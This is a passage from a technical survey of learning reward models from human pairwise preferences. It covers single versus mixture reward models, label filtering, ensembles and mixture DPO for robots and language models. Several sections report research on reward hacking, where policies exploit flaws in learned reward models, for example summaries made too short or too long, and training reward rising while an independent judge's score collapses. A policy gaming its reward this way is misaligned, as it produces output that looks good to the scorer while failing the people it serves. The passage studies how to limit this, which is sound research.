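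Some indirect evidence suggests that one reward model is enough for these tasks. With Implicit Q-Learning and a plain reward network, policies trained on the crowd's labels averaged 73.3 in locomotion, compared with 73.7 for labels computed from the task reward. In the mazes, the averages were 55.9 and 58.9. Serious conflict among annotators should have caused a larger drop. With another policy-learning algorithm, TD3BC, the locomotion average fell from 74.8 with the computed labels to 51.9 with the crowd's, but when a transformer replaced the plain network, the crowd's labels scored higher, 71.8 to 63.3. The benchmark also measures only the task reward, which the annotators' instructions closely followed.

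### A crowd that no single score fits

Pooled labels may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula even if every annotator does. Suppose half the annotators score three segments A, B and C as 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent and choose at random. The first half favour A over B in 88.1% of their answers and the second half in 50%, so the pooled share is 69.0%.

The log-odds of a share $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They undo the logistic function and give the score difference that would produce that share.

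| Pair | Share preferring the first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| B and C | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| A and C | 74.1% | 1.05 |

With a single score, the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps, which is 1.60, so 83.3% of answers would favour A. The true share is lower because the indifferent half limits the pooled share to 75%, however good A is.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general test, which is that a single score can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if they sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives $0.80 + 0.80 - 1.05 = 0.55$, so the test fails. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove an equivalent condition and work out what happens when it fails. Minimising the cross-entropy loss then finds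 the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true shares, with each pair counting in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. (Closeness here means the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities.)

If the three pairs occur equally often, the best single model sets the gap between neighbours at 0.63. It predicts that annotators will prefer A to B, and B to C, 65.2% of the time, and A to C 77.9% of the time. If annotators compare only neighbours, the model fits their labels perfectly, but it predicts that they would prefer A to C 83.3% of the time, and no label tests that prediction. The misfit can show up only if the comparisons form closed cycles, and a set of 2,000 pairs cut from long recordings may have hardly any.

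In this example, the best single model fits only slightly worse than a perfect model, with an average loss of 0.6065 compared to 0.603. A standard test would need about 1,100 labels on these three pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Failing the cycle test doesn't prove that a population contains groups. The same three shares would result if everybody scored the segments 4, 2 and 0 but answered at random half the time. Anonymous labels can't be used to distinguish this population from the divided one, however many are collected, so each person has to be asked the same question twice. People in the divided population would give the same answer about A and C both times in 73% of cases, against 62% if everybody answered at random half the time. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, a population can also fail the test when everyone shares one reward but pays more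 attention to some comparisons than to others. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning for language models, adds that one person's preferences can form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons.

Passing the test doesn't prove that people agree either. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes a population in which everyone starts from the same basic score for each text response, adds a personal bias to it, and always chooses the response with the higher total. If the difference between a person's biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution across the population, the pooled labels obey the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. A single reward model then predicts the anonymous labels as well as any model can, even though these people often disagree and never choose by mistake.

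### When a mixture predicts anonymous labels better

A model can fit the probabilities better without predicting more labels correctly. To predict as many anonymous labels as possible, it only has to pick the more popular segment in each pair. With two groups of equal size, one score can always do this.

Write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the two groups' score differences on a pair, and $g$ for the logistic function, which satisfies $1 - g(d) = g(-d)$. The pooled share is above one half exactly when

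$$\tfrac12 g(d_1) + \tfrac12 g(d_2) > \tfrac12 \iff g(d_1) > 1 - g(d_2) = g(-d_2)$$

$$\iff d_1 > -d_2 \iff d_1 + d_2 > 0.$$

So the sum of the two groups' rewards picks the more likely label on every pair. That sum is an ordinary reward function, and a mixture can achieve a higher likelihood than it does but not a higher accuracy. In the example with the indifferent half, the mixture and the single score both get 70.7% of labels right. A fitted single model may pick the less popular segment in some pairs, because training fits probabilities and may produce a score that differs from the sum.

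The proof depends on the groups being equal. Suppose 60% of people score A, B and C as 0, 1 and 2, and the other 40%, who have much stronger preferences, score them as 10, 5 and 0. A beats B and B beats C with 55.9% of the labels each, but C beats A with 52.8%, so no ordering of the three can agree with all of these results. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best single score predicts 53.0% of labels correctly and a perfect mixture predicts 54.9%.

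Three groups can produce a stronger cycle. Suppose a third of people firmly rank the segments A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A single score has to put the segments in one order, which agrees with the majority on two pairs at most. Its accuracy, again with equal numbers of each comparison, is at most

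$$\tfrac13\left(\tfrac23 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac13\right) = \tfrac59.$$

Probability averaging turns each component's scores into a preference probability and averages the probabilities. It predicts a two-thirds share on every pair and gets 67% of the labels right, compared with 56% without the mixture. A model that is also given each annotator's group gets almost 100% right.

Such cycles seem to be fairly rare among any three options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulated populations by giving random shares to the six possible rankings of three options, and about 6% of the populations had cyclic majorities. A dataset with thousands of segments contains many triples, so some cycles are likely, but each one lowers a single model's accuracy only on the pairs involved. The simulation doesn't measure how real annotators' rankings vary.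 If most annotators accept the same few priorities, as Uni-RLHF's instructions encourage, cycles should be rarer.

A mixture that predicts anonymous labels well may still have found the wrong groups. If 40% of people value A at 10 more than B and the other 60% value B at 1.6 more than A, the labels split evenly, as they would if nobody had a preference. Yet the average reward is about 3 higher for A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that different sets of hidden rewards can produce identical anonymous labels, even when the option with the highest average reward differs between them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a related proof that comparisons of two items can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that researchers would need rankings of three or more.

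### What MiCRo's lower bound measures

The best-known argument that a single reward model is inadequate is theoretical, and Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, state a version of it for text. They assume $K$ groups of annotators, each following the Bradley-Terry formula with its own reward, and prove that any single reward function $r$ has a cross-entropy loss of at least

$$L(r) \;\ge\; 2\rho K \, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_k(\bar p_k(x))\big] + H.$$

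Here $x$ is a prompt and $\bar p_k(x)$ is the probability that group $k$ prefers the first response, averaged over the pairs of responses to that prompt. The variance is across groups, and $\rho$ is the smallest share of any group on any prompt. The last term, $H$, is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows which group each label came from and what that group prefers. Shen and colleagues describe the excess over $H$ as an irreducible error of the single Bradley-Terry model and use it to motivate a mixture.

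The proof in the paper's appendix writes the excess as the average divergence between each group's true probability and the model's prediction. It then averages over response pairs, which can only lower the divergence, and uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the result below by twice the squared difference in probability. Finally, it replaces every group's share with $\rho$ and uses the fact that the mean of a set of numbers minimizes the total squared distance to them.

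The derivation of the lower bound assumes only that the model makes the same prediction for every group, not that the prediction has the Bradley-Terry form. A mixture without information about who is answering also makes the same prediction for every group, so even a perfect mixture of the true components has the same lower bound as a single model.

An exact breakdown of the loss makes this clearer:

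$$L = H + I + D.$$

$I$ is the mutual information between group and label, which measures how much a perfect predictor improves when it is given the group. $D$ is the divergence between the pooled probabilities and the model's predictions. Pukdee and colleagues show that fitting a single model minimises this divergence. A perfect mixture reduces $D$ to zero but does not change $I$. With equal numbers of each comparison, the table applies this breakdown to the best single model in three of the earlier examples, including the household that disagreed about where to put a banana.

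| Population | Group known ($H$) | Added by not knowing the group ($I$) | Added by using one score ($D$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, three shelves | 0.379 | 0.306 | 0 |
| One half indifferent | 0.483 | 0.120 | 0.0035 |
| Three groups in a cycle | 0 | 0.637 | 0.057 |

In each case, not knowing the group worsens predictions far more than using a single score does. The banana household is the most extreme case: its two members want different things, yet a mixture predicts their anonymous labels no better than one reward model.

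Another weakness of the bound is that its variance term can vanish. Shen and colleagues assume that a language model generates the two responses in a pair independently. If their order is arbitrary, each group prefers the first response exactly half the time on average, whatever its preferences. Every $\bar p_k$ is then one half, the variance is zero, and the bound reduces to $L \ge H$. Leaving out the step that averages over pairs fixes this, because the variance across groups is then computed separately for each pair. For the three-group cycle, the repaired bound gives an excess loss of at least 0.44, and the true figure for a perfect mixture is 0.637.

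The theorem is correct, but it supports learning which group an annotator belongs to, not fitting a mixture to anonymous labels. MiCRo's second stage does use extra information of this kind, namely context about what the user wants.

### Keeping one reward and filtering the labels

If the conflict is mostly error, cleaning up the labels makes more sense than adding components. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this for simulated robots that learn while annotators are still giving labels. The method relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label with a high loss early in training is more likely to be wrong.

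RIME sorts labels by their divergence from the model's prediction. For a label without a tie, this is the same as the cross-entropy loss. The method trains on labels below a lower threshold and reverses any label whose loss exceeds 6.9, which means that the model gave it a probability below one in a thousand. It leaves out those in between. The lower threshold is

$$\tau = -\ln \rho + \alpha\rho + \beta s,$$

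where $\rho$ now stands for the largest loss among trusted labels at the last update, $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the first two terms come to 2.35, which would exclude labels with a predicted probability under about 10%. The last term makes the filter more tolerant, because new behaviour from the robot can also produce high losses, and $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1 as training goes on.

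A filter that relies on the reward model's predictions will work poorly if the model starts out bad. RIME therefore first trains the reward model to predict a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, the same bonus used to train the policy before any labels arrive. This warm start keeps the robot from losing what it learned in that phase when training switches to preference labels.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks with labels computed from the task reward, reversing between 10% and 30% of them at random. They built RIME on PEBBLE, a standard method for learning from preferences online. The first two rows below show average returns, and the rest show success rates in percent. Each figure is either an average over five error rates or the result at the highest rate alone.

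| Task | PEBBLE, all rates | RIME, all rates | PEBBLE, 30% errors | RIME, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 | 838 | 431 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 416 | 125 | 301 |
| Button press | 50.1 | 85.7 | 22.0 | 80.0 |
| Hammer | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.6 | 58.5 |

RIME also did much better on a sweeping task (52.0% against 19.1%), while the two methods performed similarly on a running task. Results varied a lot between runs, and the hammer result at 30% errors has a standard deviation of 42 points. A simpler filter drops the labels with the highest loss, increasing the share it drops during training to at most 30%. It reached 74.1% on the button press, so most of the gain there doesn't depend on RIME's particular thresholds. At 30% errors, doubling the number of labels raised RIME's success rate on the button press from 38.8% to 80.0%.

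All these tests assume that each pair has one right answer. Annotators who consistently apply a minority standard would also give labels that contradict what the model has learned from everyone else, and the filter is liable to drop or reverse those labels. Yuan and colleagues make this objection in the PrefMoE paper, which uses an offline version of RIME as one of its baselines.

In a small experiment that illustrates the ambiguity, five students with no knowledge of robotics labelled 100 pairs to teach the one-legged hopper to do backflips. They were told only the goal. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward that experts had written for the task, and Cheng and colleagues count these as errors. The hopper trained with RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. If 40% of the answers had been reversed at random, 100 labels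 would have contained very little usable information. The students may instead have been fairly consistent about something the experts' reward didn't measure, but we can't tell without repeated labels.

### One reward from a hundred imperfect annotators

Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, keep all the labels and constrain the reward model instead. Their network maps each state-action pair to a normal distribution over hidden variables, draws a sample and converts it into a reward. Training adds a penalty to the usual loss for the divergence between this distribution and a standard normal. The penalty limits how much the reward can vary across inputs, so a few contradictory labels can't change it much.

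Xue and colleagues found that a large weight on this penalty worked better, although such penalties usually get a small weight so that they don't outweigh the labels. On a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run, increasing the weight from 1 to 10 and then to 100 raised the return from about 200 to 400 and then to nearly 600.

They also train several reward models and combine them with weights that add up to one, giving more weight to models whose distribution is further from the standard normal. They reason that if a model has no information about an input, its distribution will stay close to the standard normal. The result has the form of a mixture, but the weights measure confidence, and every member learns from the same labels in the same way, with nothing to encourage members to learn different standards. In the walking task, these weights gave much steadier training than a simple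 average.

The annotators in the paper's experiments were 100 programs. They all judged segments by the task's true reward, but they differed in randomness, mistake rate (up to 20%), threshold for calling a tie and short-sightedness. The most short-sighted programs gave a step ten places before the end of a segment about a tenth of the weight of the final step. "Diverse" in the paper's title thus refers mostly to kinds of error. The exception is short-sightedness, which is a stable difference in how an annotator weighs the steps in a segment, but even the short-sighted programs used the same reward.

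With these annotators, PEBBLE's return on the walking task fell to about half of the 1,000 it earned with error-free labels, and it failed to learn a workable policy for the four-legged robot. The new method nearly matched the error-free result on walking, pressing a button and hammering, and came close on running. It helped less on sweeping. On the running task, both methods fell short of the error-free result with one imperfect annotator. The new method clearly outperformed PEBBLE with ten annotators, and by a wider margin with 100.

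One would expect that pattern if the method averages out individual quirks, and it makes a single restrained model a reasonable choice for a large crowd that shares a goal. The experiments included no annotators with opposing goals. Xue and colleagues describe methods that try to capture different intentions within a crowd as a separate line of work.

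## Choosing how several reward functions are combined

A mixture gives each trajectory several scores, one from each component, but must make a single prediction for each pair of trajectories. Reward averaging averages the scores and then applies the Bradley-Terry formula once. Probability averaging applies the formula to each component's scores and then averages the resulting probabilities. Whether the averaging comes before or after the formula affects which groups of annotators the mixture can describe and what its components learn from each label.

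### The two formulas

Write $R_k(\sigma)$ for component $k$'s score and $d_k = R_k(\sigma^1) - R_k(\sigma^0)$ for the difference between its scores for the two segments. As before, $g$ is the logistic function. When both segments have the same weights $w_k$, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers $\sigma^1$ is

$$P_{\text{reward}} = g\Big(\sum_k w_k d_k\Big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad P_{\text{prob}} = \sum_k w_k\, g(d_k).$$

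For two equally weighted components with score differences of $+4$ and $-2$, reward averaging gives a mean difference of 1 and a prediction of $g(1) = 0.73$. Probability averaging gives a prediction of 0.55, the mean of the components' predictions of 0.98 and 0.12.

The predictions differ because the logistic function flattens out at large differences. If the first component's difference increases from 4 to 40, reward averaging predicts a near-certain preference for $\sigma^1$, but the probability average rises only to 0.56. A component with half the weight can contribute at most 0.5 to that average, however extreme its scores. The two rules can also favour different segments. With the original differences but weights of 0.4 and 0.6, reward averaging gives $\sigma^1$ a 60% chance of being preferred, while probability averaging gives it 46%.

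The right rule depends on how the labels were produced. If each label comes from one of several annotators who disagree, probability averaging is the exact formula for the pooled labels. In the banana household, it reproduces the 57% of answers that favoured the top shelf over the middle one, whereas averaging the two people's true scores predicts 62%. If instead every annotator weighs speed and smoothness before giving a single answer, reward averaging describes the answers better.

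### What each component learns from a label

Under reward averaging, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to one component's score difference is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_k} = w_k\,(P_{\text{reward}} - y).$$

Every component gets the same error, $P_{\text{reward}} - y$, scaled by its weight. Whether that component predicted the label well makes no difference.

For probability averaging, suppose the annotator preferred $\sigma^1$, so that the loss is $-\log P_{\text{prob}}$. The slope of $g$ is $g(1-g)$, which gives

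$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_k} = -\frac{w_k\, g(d_k)\,\big(1-g(d_k)\big)}{P_{\text{prob}}} = q_k\,\big(g(d_k) - 1\big), \qquad q_k = \frac{w_k\, g(d_k)}{P_{\text{prob}}}.$$

The factor $q_k$ is the component's responsibility for the label, which is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that this component produced it. If the annotator preferred $\sigma^0$, the same steps give $q_k = w_k(1-g(d_k))/(1-P_{\text{prob}})$ and a slope of $q_k\,g(d_k)$. In both cases the slope is $q_k(g(d_k) - y)$, the component's responsibility times its error.

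In the worked case, the slopes are as follows. A negative slope means that training raises $d_k$.

| Annotator prefers | Component | Slope, reward averaging | Responsibility | Slope, probability averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^1$ | $d_1 = +4$ | −0.134 | 0.89 | −0.016 |
| $\sigma^1$ | $d_2 = -2$ | −0.134 | 0.11 | −0.095 |
| $\sigma^0$ | $d_1 = +4$ | +0.366 | 0.02 | +0.020 |
| $\sigma^0$ | $d_2 = -2$ | +0.366 | 0.98 | +0.117 |

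The two methods differ most clearly in the third row, where the first component firmly favours $\sigma^1$ but the label is for $\sigma^0$. Reward averaging pushes this component strongly towards the label. Probability averaging attributes the label almost entirely to the other component and barely changes the first, which can therefore continue to represent a standard that some annotators don't share.

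This idea is much older than preference-based robot training. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) introduced a training procedure in which each of several networks learns to handle a subset of the cases. According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, averaging the networks' outputs discourages this specialization, because each network learns to compensate for the combined error of the others instead of concentrating on the cases where it already does better than they do.

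Probability averaging allows components to specialise but doesn't force them to. In the second row of the table, although the second component has a responsibility of only 0.11, its slope is six times the first component's, because the first has almost no error left to correct. A label that contradicts a component's prediction still has a noticeable effect on that component unless the prediction is strong. If the second component's difference were $-6$ instead of $-2$, its slope for the same label would be $-0.0025$.

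Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that components can fail to specialise. They trained five components on text responses and averaged the components' probabilities, using weights from a router that reads the prompt. The router gave all five nearly equal weights, and the components' score differences had an average correlation of 0.59. The components separated only when the researchers added penalties for even weights and for correlated scores.

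### Fixed, shared and separate weights

Averaging rewards with fixed weights has no advantage over using a single reward model, since $\sum_k w_k R_k$ is itself one reward function. No amount of data is enough to recover the components, either. For example, with two equally weighted components, adding any function of the trajectory to one and subtracting it from the other leaves every prediction unchanged.

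In text, both responses answer the same prompt, so a router can set one set of weights for the pair. It might weight accuracy heavily for a medical question and style heavily for a poem. Reward averaging then blends the rewards differently for each prompt, but still gives each response only one score. MiCRo, the text method by Shen and colleagues, combines prompt-dependent weights with probability averaging, so the mixture can also represent disagreement among people comparing responses to the same prompt.

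Robot segments share a task but usually not a starting state, so if the dataset covers only one task, weights that depend on the task alone are fixed weights. PrefMoE, by Yuan and colleagues, instead sets weights separately for each segment and averages rewards:

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_k w_k(\sigma)\, R_k(\sigma).$$

The combined function can be more flexible than any of its components, so it may predict labels better. But it still gives each segment one number, so, like a single reward model, it can't represent a cycle of preferences or two people who firmly disagree about the same pair.

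Probability averaging has a different problem with separate weights, because the two segments' predicted chances of winning may not add up to 100%. Suppose the weights are (0.8, 0.2) for $\sigma^1$ and (0.2, 0.8) for $\sigma^0$, and the score differences are again $+4$ and $-2$. Using each segment's own weights gives $\sigma^1$ an 81% chance of winning and $\sigma^0$ a 71% chance. Both predictions need to use the same weights, such as the average of the two sets.

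| Weights | Reward averaging | Probability averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Equivalent to one reward model | Can represent cycles and opposed groups |
| Set from a shared prompt | One score per response, with a blend that varies by prompt | The same, with group shares that vary by prompt |
| Set for each trajectory | One score per trajectory, and offsets matter | Needs a rule for giving the pair one set of weights |

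### When a constant changes the ranking

Adding a constant to a single reward model's scores does not change its predictions. The same is true for each component of a mixture if the two trajectories being compared have the same weights. If the mixture averages rewards using separate weights for each trajectory, adding a constant to one component can change the mixture's predictions.

Suppose two components agree completely, and both score trajectory A at 1 and trajectory B at 0. The weights are (0.8, 0.2) for A and (0.2, 0.8) for B. The mixture scores A at 1 and B at 0, and predicts that 73% of annotators will prefer A. Now add 5 to all of the second component's scores. It still ranks A above B by the same margin, but the mixture's scores become

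$$R(A) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 6 = 2, \qquad R(B) = 0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 5 = 4.$$

The mixture now predicts that only 12% will prefer A, although both components give A the higher score. In general, adding $c_k$ to each component changes the difference between the mixture's scores for A and B by $\sum_k c_k\,[w_k(A) - w_k(B)]$. Barring a coincidence, this change is zero for every pair only if the weights are the same for both trajectories or all the constants are equal.

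The labels constrain these constants during fitting, because changing one changes the predictions, but the router can still become a reward model itself. If one component always outputs 0 and the other always outputs 5, the mixture's score is five times the second weight, so the router alone determines the ranking. It would then be a mistake to read the weights as a guide to which standard applies, or to expect the mixture to follow the components' rankings when they agree.

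Taking the minimum or median of several models' scores has a related problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the result is meaningless for text reward models, because each model's scores can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt without changing its preferences. If one model scores two responses 1 and 0 and another scores them 5 and 6, the minimum always comes from the first model. If 10 is subtracted from the second model's scores, the minimum always comes from the second model, which prefers the other response.

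Their remedy adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x, y^+) + r(x, y^-)\big)^2$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\eta$ a small positive number. The penalty pulls each pair's scores towards an average of zero. That costs nothing in text. In robot data it would also pull down pairs in which both segments are good and pull up pairs in which both are bad. Subtracting each component's mean score over the whole dataset avoids this. In the example with A and B, both components would then score 0.5 and $-0.5$ whatever constant anyone had added, and the mixture would again rank A first. The subtraction should happen during fitting, since a trained mixture may already rely on its offsets.

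### Ensembles

An ensemble also contains several reward models and often averages their scores, but all of its models estimate the same reward from the same set of labels. They differ because they start from different random settings or are trained on different samples of the data, and the spread of their scores shows how uncertain the estimate is. More labels should reduce that spread, but not the differences between mixture components that represent different standards.

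Christiano and colleagues trained each member on a random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set. They put each member's rewards on a common scale before averaging. Tu and colleagues use the same order in DTR:

$$\hat r = \text{Mean}\big(\text{Norm}(\hat r_1), \dots, \text{Norm}(\hat r_N)\big).$$

In the DTR experiments, a fitted reward model gave nearly the same reward to many different steps, which left the policy little to learn from. Normalising the average of several reward models stretches these differences but also exaggerates the errors, especially overestimates. Normalising each model's rewards before combining them gave steadier training. Over nine locomotion datasets, DTR's average score was 82.9 with this normalisation and 80.3 without it. But normalisation significantly lowered performance when the policy was trained on the benchmark's true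 rewards, so it seems to help by compensating for flaws in learned rewards.

Normalisation also discards differences in scale between models, which a mixture may need. If one model scores two steps 0 and 10 and another scores them 1 and 0, a plain average strongly favours the second step, but normalising each model's scores over those two steps produces a tie. The tie is sensible if the first model's larger scale is accidental, but misleading if the scores represent two groups and one of them cares much more about the choice. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) normalises three rewards separately so that none dominates through its scale.

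A drone experiment makes fuller use of an ensemble's spread. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained five networks on the same comparisons of flight trajectories. At each step they took the mean and standard deviation of the five rewards. Summing the means gives a trajectory's score $m$, and summing the squared deviations gives its variance $v$. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers trajectory 1 is

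$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With a gap of 1 between the means and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each trajectory, the prediction is 92%. If the deviations are 2, it is only 64%.

This formula treats uncertainty about the reward as the only source of inconsistent answers. As the five networks' outputs converge, the prediction for even a tiny gap approaches 0 or 1, so the formula doesn't account for an annotator who finds two clips about equally good. The training loss includes a penalty that keeps the networks' average spread near a chosen target to stop them from becoming identical.

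The policy also receives a random bonus that tends to be larger where the networks disagree, which encourages the drone to try manoeuvres for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain. Before each round of training, the method resets the network that performed worst on the newest labels.

On a repeated vertical loop, with 1,000 labels computed from a hand-written reward, the method reached 88.4% of the score of a policy trained directly on that reward. A standard preference-based method reached 55.2%. These are averages of three runs that varied widely. The new probability formula raised the score from 239 to 281, adding the exploration bonus lowered it to 154, and adding the resets raised it to 382. Policies trained in simulation, including one trained on 1,000 labels from a single human annotator, then flew the loop on a real 220-gram drone. The annotator agreed with the hand-written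 reward on only 60.7% of the pairs they didn't call a tie.

Applying the same bonus to a mixture would be a mistake if the components represented different people. Collecting more labels would not remove their disagreement, so the bonus would keep drawing the policy towards behaviour they disagree about.

Disagreement between components is not enough to show that they represent different standards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten text reward models trained independently on the same data gave substantially different scores to the same responses. Constant offsets couldn't explain all of the difference.

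A mixture may also outperform a single reward model simply because combining models cancels some of their errors, so an ensemble of the same size is a fairer comparison. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of responses to prompts with images and text, found that no single reward model averaged above 81.0 on three benchmarks, while a simple average of several models reached 82.6. More elaborate weighting had no clear advantage.

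### Merging the components into one model

Ensembles can also limit reward hacking, in which a policy exploits mistakes in its reward model. In text experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging five reward models reduced hacking but didn't end it, because the models shared some errors. Summarisers wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual accuracy and too long when trained for general quality. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members shared pretraining.

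Running several models for every score takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, trains several components and then merges them into one network. The components are copies of the feed-forward layers inside a language model, not complete reward functions. These layers process each token separately after attention has gathered information from the other tokens.

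Each such layer becomes eight copies. One copy is always active and has a fixed weight of 0.75. A router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token and divides the remaining 0.25 among them. After training on preference labels, the method replaces the eight copies with one whose parameters are their weighted average:

$$\Theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.75\,\Theta_0 + \sum_{e=1}^{7} \bar w_e\,\Theta_e, \qquad \sum_{e=1}^{7} \bar w_e = 0.25.$$

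The seven smaller weights come from a short extra round of training on 1,000 pairs of responses.

Merging copies by averaging their parameters can give a different result from averaging their outputs. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a parameter and replaces negative results with zero. With an input of 2, copies whose parameters are 1 and $-1$ output 2 and 0, which average to 1. The merged unit has a parameter of 0 and outputs 0. Merging works only if the copies remain similar enough to keep such differences small, and starting them from identical parameters presumably helps. After merging, the separate standards can no longer be reweighted for different people.

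Fu and Xue tested for reward hacking by training small language models on the merged reward and scoring their responses with a larger reward model. With an ordinary reward model based on TinyLlama-1.1B, the training reward kept rising while the larger model's score rose early and then collapsed. With UMM-RM, the larger model's score also fell after its peak but stayed well above its level with the ordinary model. The larger model was trained on the same preference labels, so it could share some of the smaller reward models' errors and fail to detect them.

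Another language model judged the final responses in pairs. UMM-RM with six active copies won 36.4% of comparisons against the ordinary reward model and lost 21.3%, with the rest tied. Against a plain average of four reward models, it won 22.0% and lost 17.6%. The version with four active copies won 11.8% against that average and lost 17.1%.

Merging itself doesn't seem to be what prevents hacking. With four active copies, the merged model reached high scores sooner and held them fairly steadily. With six, it peaked higher and then declined, while the unmerged model generally kept improving. The weight of the permanent copy also matters. At 0.1, the training reward rose late in the run while the larger model's score fell, which is the usual sign of hacking. A weight of 0.5 gave the best final score, and 0.75 gave the highest peak.

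The saving in computation is clearer. The merged model scored a batch of responses in 382 milliseconds, the same as an ordinary reward model. The unmerged version took 2.4 times as long, and the ensemble of four took 4.0 times as long. Training took about two hours, compared with one for the ordinary model and four for the ensemble. Some of the accuracy gains are less impressive because the ordinary models were weak. The one built on Qwen2.5-0.5B predicted 38.6% of the labels correctly on a harmlessness test, worse than guessing, and UMM-RM raised this to 50.8%.

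### Training policies with a mixture

Policy training requires one number for each trajectory, but probability averaging only predicts the outcomes of comparisons. Wang and colleagues train their text model with probability averaging and then use the weighted average of the components' scores as the reward. This is convenient, but with unequal weights the reward can be higher for a response that the trained model predicts most people would reject, as in the earlier case with weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

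Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO, which Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, developed for language models, train a separate policy for each component. They build on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that fits a policy to preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO treats the policy's own probabilities as a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

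Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ sets the scale. If $\beta$ is 1 and training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another, their rewards differ by $\ln 4$. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that 80% of annotators will prefer the first.

With several policies, each has its own implied reward and its own prediction for every pair, and probability averaging combines the predictions. Training alternates between three steps:

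1. Compute each policy's responsibility $q_k$ for each label, with the formula given earlier.
2. Update each policy on the labels, weighted by its responsibilities. The update includes a correction for the way the method combines rewards.
3. Update the mixing weights to match the responsibilities.

In Mix-DPO the weights are the same for every prompt, and each new weight is the policy's average responsibility. If the data consisted of the two opposing labels in the earlier table, the first component's responsibilities would be 0.89 and 0.02, and its new weight would be 0.46. In MoE-DPO a router predicts the responsibilities from the prompt, and can also take user information as input. Bohne and colleagues say that minimising the probability-averaging loss directly makes the gradients unstable. Direct minimisation has the same gradient as their method when the responsibilities are computed,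 so any difference in stability must come from holding the responsibilities fixed during the updates.

For the policy objective they also define a combined reward, which is neither of the two averages:

$$r(x,y) = \ln \sum_k w_k\, e^{r_k(x,y)}.$$

This is a soft maximum, so a response scores well if any component rates it highly. Offsets matter here even when both responses have the same weights. Suppose one component scores two responses 4 and 0, the other scores them 0 and 2, and the components have equal weight. Putting the combined rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first response an 87% chance of being preferred. Adding 10 to both of the second component's scores cuts that to 12%, the same as the second component predicts alone.

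Bohne and colleagues tested Mix-DPO by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. They computed the preference labels from three standards: positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar. One version used three output layers on a shared network, and another used three complete copies of GPT-2.

| Model | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
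| Shared network, fixed equal weights | 0.646 | 0.318 | 0.239 |
| Shared network, learned weights | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Three separate models | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.465 |

Both learned-weight mixtures did better than ordinary DPO on sentiment and grammar but worse on informativeness. Learning the weights added little to the shared version. The large gain in grammar required three separate models, which together have about three times as many parameters as ordinary DPO.

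The three components hardly divided the labels between them. Each began with a responsibility of one third, and after training their average responsibilities for the labels of their matching standards were about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. This is a very small separation, although Bohne and colleagues call it clear. The three output layers did produce measurably different reviews when used alone, with average sentiment scores of 0.720, 0.616 and 0.632.

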